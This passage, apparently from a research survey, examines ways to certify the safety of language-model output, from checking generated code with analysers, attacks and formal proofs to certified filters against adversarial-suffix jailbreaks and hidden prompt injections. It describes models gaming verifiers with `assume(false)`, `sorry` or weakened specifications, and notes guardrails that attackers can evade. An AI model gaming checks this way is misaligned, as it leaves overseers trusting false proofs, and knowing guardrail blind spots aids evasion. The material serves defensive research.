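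BEAVER's risky verdicts are therefore more reliable than its safe ones. If these averages held for every prompt, the true rate of insecure code would be 0.96/0.79, or about 1.2, times the flagged rate, and a prompt certified at 10% might be at 12%. The error on a single prompt can be much larger, because the likely answers tend to be versions of the same line, and a set of rules may catch nearly all of them or none. The rules catch the original insecure line of each snippet in the BEAVER test, but they could miss every answer from a model that wrote an insecure copying loop instead.

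More sophisticated analysers miss weaknesses too. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) recounts a comparison from SecurityEval, an earlier benchmark, on code written by the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. CodeQL, a static analyser that traces how data moves between functions, found the targeted weakness in 18% of the programs, while people who read the code found it in 74%. Even if all of CodeQL's findings were right, it missed three-quarters of the insecure programs.

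Two analysers can give different results for the same code. *PurpCode* (2025) compared CodeQL with Amazon's CodeGuru on models' answers to CyberSecEval prompts. In one example, CodeQL flagged an unassigned variable but missed a flaw that lets an attacker exhaust the computer's resources, which CodeGuru caught. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), the results of CodeQL and Semgrep, another common analyser, often differ from experts' assessments of generated code. Changing the analyser could therefore change a certificate even if the model and the prompts stayed the same.

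In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran two analysers, Semgrep and the Python-specific Bandit, on 1,355 Python files from three security datasets to see what both would miss. The analysers found nothing in 654 of the files. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, then read these 654 files and flagged possible weaknesses in 235. An agent built on the same model wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated environment, and a weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five runs demonstrated it. Weaknesses were confirmed in 83 files, or 12.7% of those that both analysers had passed.

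The true share of insecure files in this collection could be higher, since nobody attacked the 419 files in which the model flagged no weakness. The share is probably lower in ordinary code, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a dataset of adversarial programs. In SecurityEval, whose tasks are closer to everyday programming, only 2 of 37 flagged weaknesses were confirmed. The model may also have confirmed some of its own false alarms. It confirmed all 29 cases it had flagged for weak random numbers, but Pourleyli and colleagues point out that confirming this weakness often takes no more than showing that a generator isn't cryptographic.

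One finding depends less on the dataset. Neither analyser reported CWE-338 in any of the 1,355 files, although the agent confirmed 15 cases. Running an analyser on more code doesn't help it find a class of weakness that its rules don't cover.

Speed is the main argument for rules. The two analysers took 77 seconds to check the whole collection, while the language model took almost 29 hours to find and attack the suspected weaknesses. BEAVER may have to check thousands of possible answers to one prompt, so its checker must be nearly instant.

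### Running attacks on the code

A successful attack is better evidence than a matching rule, because it shows that the program is insecure whatever its code looks like. *CWEval* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests code by attacking it. The version that Santos de Moura and colleagues used has 119 tasks in five programming languages and covers 31 CWEs. The model gets the start of a source file, with the imports, a function's name and inputs, and a comment that describes what the function should do without mentioning security. One set of tests then checks whether the completed function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger the weakness.

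A failed attack proves much less, since a different one might succeed. Attack tests therefore raise few false alarms but can still miss flaws.

The functional tests are included because code can pass a security check by doing nothing. A model that has to copy a name into a buffer can produce a function with an empty body, which no rule matches and no attack works on. BEAVER's checker would accept the empty function, and it would also accept a refusal. Some of the prompts that BEAVER certified as safe may therefore be ones on which the model writes nothing useful, and the certificate doesn't separate these from prompts that get good code.

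Training for security can have the same effect. *CWEval* found that a model trained with SafeCoder, a method meant to make generated code more secure, wrote much less code that was both functional and secure than the original model did. Santos de Moura and colleagues, however, describe SafeCoder as preserving functionality. A security score alone could not settle this disagreement, because it would improve whether the model had learned to write better code or just less code.

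### Measuring security and correctness together

The usual remedy is to count an answer as good only if it passes both sets of tests. *CWEval* calls its joint measure func-sec@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is both functional and secure. If b of n samples for a task pass both sets of tests, then

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n all fail, and the benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. A second measure, func@k, counts samples that pass the functional tests, whether or not they are secure.

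Suppose 60 of 100 samples work and 45 of those also withstand the attack. Then func@1 is 60% and func-sec@1 is 45%. The difference of 15 percentage points, which researchers call the functionality-security gap, is the share of all samples that work but are insecure. A programmer who accepts a working program has a 15/60, or 25%, chance of getting an insecure one.

Larger values of k make the model look better. With the same 100 samples, func-sec@10 is 99.8%, but this would only help a programmer who could recognise the secure program among the ten, so func-sec@1 is more relevant to safety.

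*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) also uses joint success as its main outcome. It reports the two parts separately as well, so readers can see when a method improves one but worsens the other.

### Scores in 2026

Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models from seven companies, with 100 samples per task. Among the companies' newest flagship models in the study, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code 94% of the time, so about 66% of its programs were both functional and secure, and about 30% of its working programs were insecure. Only about 38% of the programs written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, were both functional and secure. Some of this improvement may have come from CWEval's tasks leaking into training data, since the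 benchmark is older than most of the models.

Models have hardly improved at avoiding some weaknesses. In log injection (CWE-117), an attacker forges a separate entry in a program's log by hiding a line break in a message. Removing line breaks before writing the message would prevent this, yet nearly all the working code that the models wrote for these tasks leaves them in. Newer models can also do worse than older ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, writes less secure code than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 classes of weakness that the models handled worst.

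The surrounding code can affect security as much as the model does. In a Python task about YAML, a format for configuration files, the prompt imports a loader that can run code hidden in the file. Most samples used this loader, and every one that did was insecure. The one in five that called the library's safe function were all secure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none of the working samples was insecure. A prompt distribution for a code certificate should therefore include the libraries and existing code that programmers actually work with.

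Scores are much lower on larger tasks. *RealSec-bench* (2026) tested five models on tasks in real software projects, and none reached 6% on its joint measure with one attempt. In BaxBench, another benchmark, models write the complete server side of a web service. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that BaxBench's attacks succeed against around half of the applications that pass its functional tests.

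The figures for coding agents come from *Agent Security League*, a public ranking by Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that generated code is insecure. In an entry from April 2026, the agent Cursor with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced working solutions for 84.9% of the tasks but secure ones for only 24.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken the lead on both measures, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*.

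Even these scores may be too high. Endor Labs audited its results and found that some agents had passed by recalling solutions from their training data, as it describes in *Recall, Not Reasoning*. New tasks would reduce this problem. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) presents a program that generates tasks like those in BaxBench, with functional tests and attacks.

### From joint scores to joint certificates

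None of these scores is a certificate for code in general, because nobody drew the tasks at random from a stated distribution. Researchers could still use the tests as a checker to bound a model's failure rate on individual prompts. If all 100 samples for a CWEval task passed both sets of tests, the model's failure rate on that prompt would be below 3.0% at 95% confidence. Applying the Bonferroni correction to make the claim for all 119 tasks at once would raise the bound for each task to 7.5%.

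Exact bounds are harder to combine with such tests, which need a complete function. Most functions are too long, and therefore too improbable, for BEAVER to reach. BEAVER also can't reject a partial function for not working, because it might work once complete.

A joint certificate needs an upper bound on how often the model writes code that works but is insecure. This is the most dangerous outcome because programmers usually notice code that doesn't work. That bound alone would again reward useless code, so the certificate also needs a lower bound on how often the code is both functional and secure. In the example with 60 working samples out of 100, Clopper-Pearson intervals show with 95% confidence that at most 23.5% of the model's answers work but are insecure, and that at least 35.0% are functional and secure.

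## Proving or constraining each program a model writes

A developer can run only programs that come with a proof, instead of bounding how often a model writes insecure code. The proof shows that the program meets a formal specification on every possible input, and a proof checker verifies the proof automatically. The guarantee applies to the program itself, so it doesn't depend on the model's weights, temperature or prompt, or on whether a model wrote the code.

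### From specification to verified program

The specification of a certificate covers a model's answers to many prompts. A formal specification covers a single program and states in logic what it must do. It usually consists of preconditions, which must be true when the program starts, and postconditions, which must be true when it finishes. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification of a function that finds the largest number in a list looks like this:

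```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` lines are postconditions that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

The model writes the program and its annotations, which are the hints that the verifier needs to complete the proof. The most important annotation is often a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. Here the invariant would be that m is the largest number read so far. The verifier turns the program, the specification and the annotations into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which tries to prove them. If the solver fails, the model gets an error message, for example that the invariant might not hold after a repetition of the loop. The model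 then tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language common in systems software. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, the specification becomes a theorem about the program. The model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

No checker can be right about every program, so verifiers avoid false approvals by rejecting any program they can't prove correct, including some that are correct.

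### A proof before every dangerous call

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in 1997 so that a computer could run a program from an untrusted source after checking a proof that came with it. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, apply this to code from language models. Most programmers can't write formal specifications, so in the prototype the programmer only picks a safety property from a list, such as "no path traversal". The prototype still relies on people to translate each property into preconditions on the library functions that can do damage, such as those that open, read and write files. Any program that calls one of these functions needs a proof that the preconditions hold before the call. The method assumes that generated code can reach the file system only through these functions.

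Kamran and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a function that adds a filename to the folder path `/home/user/documents/`. In Python, without the prototype, GPT-4 wrote a function that simply joined the two. This allows path traversal, in which someone enters a filename that leads outside the folder. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so the filename `../../../etc/passwd` leads to the computer's list of user accounts.

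In the Dafny version, the model had to use a `Join` function with eleven preconditions. Two of them, simplified, are:

```
method Join(folder: string, file: string) returns (path: string)
  requires file != ""
  requires !HasDangerousPattern(file)   // no ".." in the name
```

GPT-4's first attempt passed the verifier. Simplified in the same way, it reads:

```
method CreateFullPath(file: string) returns (path: string)
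  requires file != ""
  requires !HasDangerousPattern(file)
{
  path := Join("/home/user/documents/", file);
}
```

This function has the same preconditions as `Join`, so it leaves checking the filename to its caller. If another Dafny program calls it with a name that a user typed, Dafny rejects the call unless an earlier line has tested the name. But if unverified code in another language calls the compiled function, nothing enforces the preconditions, and the user can again reach files outside the folder. The guarantee therefore holds only if all the code that handles the input, from the point where it arrives, is verified.

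A model could also write preconditions that contradict each other. A function that requires its input to be both empty and not empty passes the verifier whatever its code does, because no call can meet its preconditions. Kamran and colleagues test for this by adding the line `assert false` to the function, which Dafny can prove only if the program can never reach that line.

The published case study consists of this one task, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

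### How often models succeed

Success rates depend heavily on how much of the work the model has to do. The table gives the best result for a single model on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | The model gets | The model writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVAPPS, 2025 | Description and theorems | Program and proofs in Lean | 30% of theorems |
| Vericoding, 2025 | Specification | Program and proof | Dafny 67.5%, Verus 30.9%, Lean 17.9% |
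| VeriContest, May 2026 | Specification and program | Proof in Verus | 13.8% on the first attempt |
| VeriContest, October 2026 | Specification and program | Proof in Lean | 100% with retries |
| VeriContest, May 2026 | Description | Specification, program and proof | 6.8% on the first attempt |

The FVAPPS result is from *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025), which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 50 rounds of feedback per theorem. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) allowed five attempts on most tasks. It also reports higher figures of 82%, 44% and 27%, which count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it.

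*VeriContest* (2026) contains about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. In May, the strongest model wrote correct code from a description 97.5% of the time and a correct specification 57.2% of the time, but it seemed far from being able to prove its code correct. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for every problem (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem.

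The researchers work for Asymptotic, which built the tool, and their agents had many advantages over the models tested in May. The agents could run Lean without limit before submitting a proof, and could submit up to 40 times. To separate the model's effect from the tool's, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The known Verus proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have been trained on them, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed to copy. Cheap models have improved as well. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort.

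Writing the specification is now the harder problem. A model that writes a correct specification 57% of the time can complete the whole task on the first attempt at most 57% of the time, however good its proofs are. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks mostly test single stages rather than whether a model can complete the whole process alone. Smaller open-weight models can struggle even to produce something that passes verification. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of seven such models failed on all 11 problems when given only a description, though Gemma 4 31B succeeded on up to six.

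### Specifications that ask too little

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and a weak specification is easy to miss. One FVAPPS problem is to find the lowest price at which a candidate can win every vote in an election, where some voters want money and others follow the crowd. The four theorems printed for it state that the price is at least zero, no more than the cost of bribing everyone, zero if no voter needs persuading, and zero in one particular case. A program that always returns zero satisfies all four. The person Dougherty and Mehta recruited for comparison spent ten hours writing a real solution and proved none of the theorems about it.

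Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their successful results and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

A verifier can even accept a program that has no postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code that is then converted to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, a set of simple coding tasks. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they would finish without certain errors. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a named definition in the specification. This measure is strict, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to one. The earlier system also never asked for postconditions, and Vempaty and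 colleagues blame how people report its results, not the system.

Their own system requires every program to have a postcondition tied to the specification, but the model writes the specification too. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. A wrong specification is the most likely cause, though some failures could be due to the tests or to the conversion from Dafny to Rust. When the same model writes both the specification and the program, the guarantee depends on who wrote the code, because the same misunderstanding of the task can enter both.

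Testing the specification can catch some of these errors. *VeriContest* includes correct outputs that a specification must accept and altered ones that it must reject. For the function that finds the largest number, the postcondition "the result is at least zero" would accept 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. A test that requires the specification to reject 0 for that input would reveal the mistake.

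Safety properties that people write in advance can have gaps too. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes an agent that must prove in Lean that each file operation meets certain conditions before carrying it out. In a test with unsafe operations planted among the agent's proposals, this requirement blocked 67% of the unsafe ones, compared with 28% for a list of banned patterns. The rest got through with valid proofs because the conditions didn't cover them.

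### Hidden assumptions, slow programs and faulty verifiers

Verification languages let programmers assume a statement without proving it, which is useful in unfinished work. In Verus, a model can write `assume(false)`, and the verifier will accept whatever comes after it because everything follows logically from a false statement. Lean's equivalent is `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. A model may use these shortcuts to pass the verifier, so Bursuc and colleagues search each answer for them before running the verifier. They also prevent models from making changes to the specification, such as replacing a postcondition with `true`.

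Lean allows a stricter check because it can list every assumption that a proof depends on. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if the theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the original and the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This check catches `sorry` even inside a lemma that the proof uses.

Specifications also leave out much of what a program does. *AxDafny* (2026) presents an agent that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 competitive-programming tasks of medium difficulty. After conversion to Python, only six passed the original tests; 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. The conversion may have slowed them down, but the specifications didn't limit running time, so a program could meet them however slow it was.

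Running time can also leak secrets. A function that compares a password with the correct one might stop at the first wrong character. It meets the postcondition "returns true exactly when the two match", yet an attacker who measures how long it takes can work out the password one character at a time. The path example has a similar gap, because its proof covers only the text of the filename, and a link stored inside the documents folder could still lead to a file elsewhere.

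Finally, the verifier itself could be wrong. Dafny and Verus depend on large, complicated solvers, and a bug in one could let a false proof through. A Lean proof is safer in this respect because anyone can recheck it from the file, whereas Serbanuta and colleagues point out that nobody can recheck a Verus verdict outside Verus. But their own tool has to translate Rust into Lean first, and a mistake there would produce a valid proof about a different program. They ran the translated versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and got the same output as the Rust originals every time. They checked the translated specifications less thoroughly. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007, but for 178 of the others the researchers reviewed only a sample of 40. They found no errors in the sample, but the rest could still contain a few.

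### Forbidding tokens while the model writes

A developer can also use constrained decoding to restrict what the model writes. At each step, the software sets the probability of any token that would break a rule to zero and rescales the others. To ban the unsafe copying function `strcpy`, for example, it removes the token `cpy` whenever the text so far ends in `str`.

Banning the token guarantees that `strcpy` never appears in the output, whatever the prompt, but it can make the model write something worse. Suppose a model would begin the next line with `str` 90% of the time and with `snprintf`, a safe alternative, 10% of the time. After `str`, it would continue with `cpy` 90% of the time, `cat` 6% and `ncpy` 4%. The table compares the ban with a slower method, letting the model write freely and discarding every program that contains `strcpy`.

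| Function | No rule | Token banned | Programs thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| `strcat` | 5.4% | 54% | 28% |
| `strncpy` | 3.6% | 36% | 19% |
| `snprintf` | 10% | 10% | 53% |

When the token that would complete `strcpy` is banned, the model uses `strcat` more than half the time. `strcat` can overflow the buffer just as `strcpy` can, and it also makes the program incorrect because it adds text to the end of a string instead of replacing it. The ban comes too late to help because the model has already written `str` and can't go back.

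*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by keeping several partial programs at once and continuing the most promising ones. Its rules can also require text, such as a template for checking that an array index is within bounds, and the software inserts the required tokens if the model doesn't produce them. On a benchmark of 91 prompts, CodeGen, a small model of the time, wrote secure and correct code 51% of the time under these rules, compared with 36% for a version of CodeGen trained to write secure code but run without them. The measure counts only programs that pass the functional tests, so the 51% already reflects any loss of correctness.

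However, the rules were specific to each prompt, and whoever wrote them had to know which weakness to expect. Requiring a bounds check also doesn't ensure that the check is in the right place. Like a static analyser's rules, the guarantee is about the program's text, so it misses unsafe code written in unexpected forms.

Later researchers have used a programming language's type system as the rule. Types distinguish numbers from text, for example, so a type checker rejects a program that divides a word by two. In type-constrained generation, the software allows a token only if some continuation of the program would still pass the type checker. Any program the model finishes is therefore free of type errors. This prevents many compilation errors but few security flaws, because `../../../etc/passwd` is text like any other filename. If a library gave checked filenames their own type, the type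 rule would enforce part of the precondition on `Join`.

Enforcing a full specification token by token is hard. Fu and colleagues observe that a partial program that hasn't yet checked its input may still do so later, so the software can't determine whether to stop it. They also tried revising all of a program's tokens together, which allows rules about the whole program.

### One program or many

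A proof about one program covers every input to it, while a certificate for the model limits only the average rate of flaws across the programs it writes. Suppose a developer certifies that at most 1% of the programs a model writes for some distribution of prompts allow path traversal. Out of 1,000 such programs, about ten might have the flaw, and the certificate doesn't identify which. If each program has a proof that it uses only safe filenames, the developer can rely on every one, as far as the specification captures the danger. But each new program needs its own proof, which the model may fail to produce.

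If a tester repeats a statistical test until the model passes, the resulting certificate is worthless, whereas a proof found on the fortieth attempt is as valid as one found on the first. But retries give the model more chances to find a program that meets a weak specification without doing what the user wanted. If many programs share a safety property, a gap in that property can leave the same flaw in all of them.

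A developer can estimate how often verified programs fail their users by testing a random sample of them. The result is a statistical certificate of the average failure rate for the model and the verifier together.

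## Filters and decoders with guarantees

Most requests to a chatbot have no formal specification, so nobody can prove an answer correct the way a verifier proves a program correct. A developer can still put filters around the model and prove a bound for the whole system. The proof depends on how well the filters recognise harm, but it doesn't require the model itself to behave well.

### Erasing tokens from a prompt

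Erase-and-check (Kumar et al., 2023) runs a safety filter on a prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens deleted from the end. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these, and its guarantee can be derived in three lines.

1. An attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P and sends P + α.
2. One of the texts that the filter checks is P + α without its last |α| tokens, which is P itself.
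3. Erase-and-check therefore flags P + α whenever the filter flags P, so Pr(erase-and-check flags P + α) ≥ Pr(the filter flags P).

This argument holds however the attacker chose the suffix, so a tester can certify the system against every suffix within the limit by running the filter on harmful prompts with no suffix added. Llama 2 flagged 92% of these prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful prompts in its test set, though with a sample of that size, the true miss rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 3.0% at 95% confidence. Without the procedure, an attack that optimised just 12 added tokens cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

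The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For an incoming prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 may come from the attacker, the number of texts to check is:

| Where the added tokens may be | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

On short prompts of about 14 tokens, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to cover six. Checking only a random 30% of the remainders still caught over 90% of the prompts with an adversarial suffix, presumably because a request missing its last few words often still looks harmful. But this faster version has no guarantee, since it may skip the one remainder that equals P.

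More checks also mean more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in 1,000 and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 2% of harmless prompts and 1,800 checks would flag over 80%. The errors are not independent, because the remainders of one prompt overlap. Even so, Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when it checked for blocks in any position. DistilBERT still passed 98% of harmless prompts when checking for blocks of up to 30 tokens. Its training data included fragments of harmless prompts, labelled as harmless.

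The proof covers only added tokens. An attacker who rewords the request or translates it into another language is outside the guarantee.

### Keeping a model on its topic

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* presents VALID, a procedure that bounds the probability of off-topic answers, whatever the prompt. The deployer of a health chatbot, for example, trains a small guide model, G, from scratch on medical text alone. VALID then compares G with the main model, L.

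1. L writes an answer y, of N tokens, to the prompt x.
2. The system computes L(y | x), the probability that L gives this answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives it without seeing the prompt.
3. If log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) is at most k × N, where k is a threshold that the deployer sets, the system returns the answer.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer.

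On any one try, L writes y with probability L(y | x), and the system returns it only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The probability of returning y is therefore never above 2^(kN) × G(y), and T tries multiply this by at most T. If M(y | x) is the probability that the whole system answers x with y, then

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

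Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and an answer has 20 tokens. If the answer is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of about 1/4, the bound is 2⁶⁰, which is above 1 and so restricts nothing. If the answer is off topic and each token gets about 1/1,000, the bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Short off-topic answers are harder to exclude, because the bound for one with two tokens is about 1/1,000.

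In the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. The researchers chose k to keep the bound below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic answer in their test set. The system then refused 15% of on-topic answers, and its score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the score was 47.7%.

However, these bounds apply to each off-topic answer separately, while a deployer wants to limit the chance of getting any off-topic answer. That chance is the sum of the probabilities of all off-topic answers. The number of such answers grows exponentially with length, and the paper states that the sum is intractable. For a busy chatbot, the paper suggests a bound of 10⁻⁹ per answer. If a million off-topic answers each had that probability, one request in 1,000 would produce one of them.

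Adding up the bounds for all off-topic answers of N tokens gives T × 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide writes any of them. With k = 5 and N = 20, the total is below 1 only if the guide goes off topic less than about once in 10³⁰ answers, which nobody could check by sampling. VALID can therefore prove that a particular off-topic answer is extremely unlikely, but it hasn't proved that off-topic answers are unlikely overall.

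The guide also evaluates each answer without its context. In the paper's example, "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax chatbot to a question about tax returns, but the system might also accept it when the question is how often to shower. Because a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, an answer that recommends a drug and one that warns against it could both pass.

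### Choosing a threshold from data

Any filter that gives a score needs a threshold. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses labelled examples (calibration data) to set the threshold so that the expected loss on the next input stays below a target α.

Suppose a filter gives each answer a risk score, and the system withholds answers that score above the threshold. The loss is 1 if the system shows a bad answer and 0 otherwise, so raising the threshold can only increase the loss. With n calibration examples, the developer picks the highest threshold for which

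(bad answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the system may show at most nine bad answers in the calibration data.

Adding 1 counts the next input as a failure in advance. If the developer knew that input's true loss, they could choose the highest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 inputs at or below α. This threshold would be at least as high as the actual one, because the true loss is never more than 1. The next input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at this threshold would equal their average, which is at most α. The actual threshold is at least as strict, so the expected loss there can't be greater.

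This argument requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but last year's calibration data and prompts from an attacker who has studied the filter, taken together, do not, because the attacker's prompts always come last.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs. A system that fails on 0.1% of ordinary questions and on 90% of questions about overdoses meets a 1% target if only one question in 100 is about overdoses. Withheld answers count towards the average. If the system withholds 90% of its answers, it can meet the same target even if one in ten of the answers it shows is bad.

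### Targets that no filter can meet

A system can meet almost any error target by withholding nearly all its answers. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) proves how much a system must withhold to keep the average error among the answers it shows at or below α. The paper studies structured outputs, such as names extracted from a text.

Let μ be the model's average error without a filter, M the largest error that one answer can have, and p the share of answers shown. The shown answers contribute at most αp to the average error and the withheld ones at most M(1 − p), so

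μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p)

Solving for the share withheld gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

M is 1 whenever an answer can be completely wrong. On one test of finding names in text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24%. To reach 10%, any system built on it must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, even if its filter ranks every answer perfectly. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error of 42% and would have to withhold at least 35.6%. Kotte calls the algebra elementary, but it lets a developer rule out a target before building anything. It also applies to safety. If a model gives harmful answers to half of a set of jailbreaks, a system built on it must withhold at least 49% of its answers to keep the harmful share of those it shows to 1% or less.

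Kotte then tried to certify 716 configurations, which combined six open-weight models, eight datasets, up to six reliability scores and error targets from 5% to 20%. At 90% confidence for each configuration, a standard bound based on Hoeffding's inequality certified 51, a bound that accounts for the variance certified 72, and a method based on betting certified 80, or 11%. The betting method starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets repeatedly that the error is below the target, and certifies the configuration if the money reaches ten units. If the error is at or above the target, the money can't grow on average, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units.

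With an error target of 10%, Kotte could certify almost nothing except extraction into JSON, a structured data format, where the average error was 3%. With the target relaxed to 40%, Kotte could still certify only 28% of the configurations for finding names and 13% of those for answering questions.

Thresholds often failed on new data. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and tested it on another where the model's error was above the target, the system still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't prevent this at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested. A monitor that received the true error of every answer correctly certified none of the 16 unsafe cases, but a deployed system rarely gets such complete feedback.

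### Checking an answer claim by claim

*C-SafeGen* describes a decoder that checks the text after each claim, roughly a sentence, to avoid wasting time by discarding a whole answer over one bad sentence. It treats a claim as complete when a full stop or new line becomes likely enough. A guardrail model then scores the answer so far, and if it doesn't rate the text as safe by a wide enough margin, the decoder deletes the latest claim and writes another. When the decoder gets stuck, it randomly changes the model's stored internal state to produce different continuations. With caching, this took under five seconds per answer, compared with over 40 seconds for writing ten answers and picking the safest.

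To certify the decoder, a tester runs it on n calibration prompts and computes an upper bound on the average risk score. If every score is zero, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n) at confidence 1 − δ, the same as for n clean samples. The theorem is worded as a limit on the risk of an output, but its proof limits only the average risk. In tests on harmful requests with optimised suffixes, the decoder had the lowest bounds of the six methods compared. Every configuration certified for an average risk of 10% also stayed below 10% on the test prompts.

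The paper also claims that, without the random disturbances, the decoder gives each safe answer the same probability as a system that discards whole answers until one passes. This is false in simple cases, even under the paper's assumption that an answer with an unsafe beginning is always unsafe. Suppose a model begins with sentence A or sentence B equally often, and the guardrail accepts both. It then accepts 90% of the continuations after A and 10% of those after B. Discarding whole answers would leave 90% beginning with A. The decoder deletes only the latest claim, so it keeps whichever beginning it wrote first, and A and B remain equally common. Banning tokens during code generation distorts a model's output in the same way. The error doesn't affect the risk bound, which comes from the decoder's actual answers.

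More seriously, the same guardrail normally both filters the claims and supplies the risk scores. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are harmful, and the guardrail passes 5 of these along with all 50 harmless ones. About 9% of the answers that users see would be harmful, but the guardrail would score them all as safe. *C-SafeGen* acknowledges that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. A tester could avoid this circularity by having people, or at least a different model, label the calibration answers.

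### Certifying the instructions of a judge

Some guardrails return only a verdict, with no score on which to set a threshold. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) adjust the guardrail's system prompt instead. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model prompted to block or allow each text. They look for a system prompt that lets through as much harmless text as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a target with 90% confidence.

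The simpler method, CPS, has a program write 20 candidate prompts from training data. It tests each candidate on separate data and computes a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its miss rate, with a Bonferroni correction for the 20 candidates. It then picks the prompt that allows the largest amount of harmless text from those whose bound is below the target.

CPS fails if none of the 20 candidates is good enough. The other method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites prompts based on how earlier ones performed. Repeated tests on the same data would normally invalidate the bound, because the search could overfit that data. CRISP therefore first estimates a cautious bound from the training data and uses the protected data only to check it. If the check succeeds, the search receives only that result. If it fails, the search receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed budget. The search stops when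 the budget runs out.

The table shows results on BIPIA, a test in which attackers hide instructions inside ordinary documents. The judge was GPT-4o mini.

| Guardrail | Attacks missed | Harmless text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, original prompt | 60% | 90% |
| Judge, CPS, 10% target | 6% | 84% |
| Judge, CRISP, 10% target | 2% | 58% |
| Judge, CPS, 20% target | 12% | 86% |
| Judge, CRISP, 20% target | 11% | 86% |
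| PIGuard | 15% | 86% |
| Prompt Guard | 13% | 78% |
| ProtectAI | 88% | 88% |
| Model Armor | 94% | 98% |

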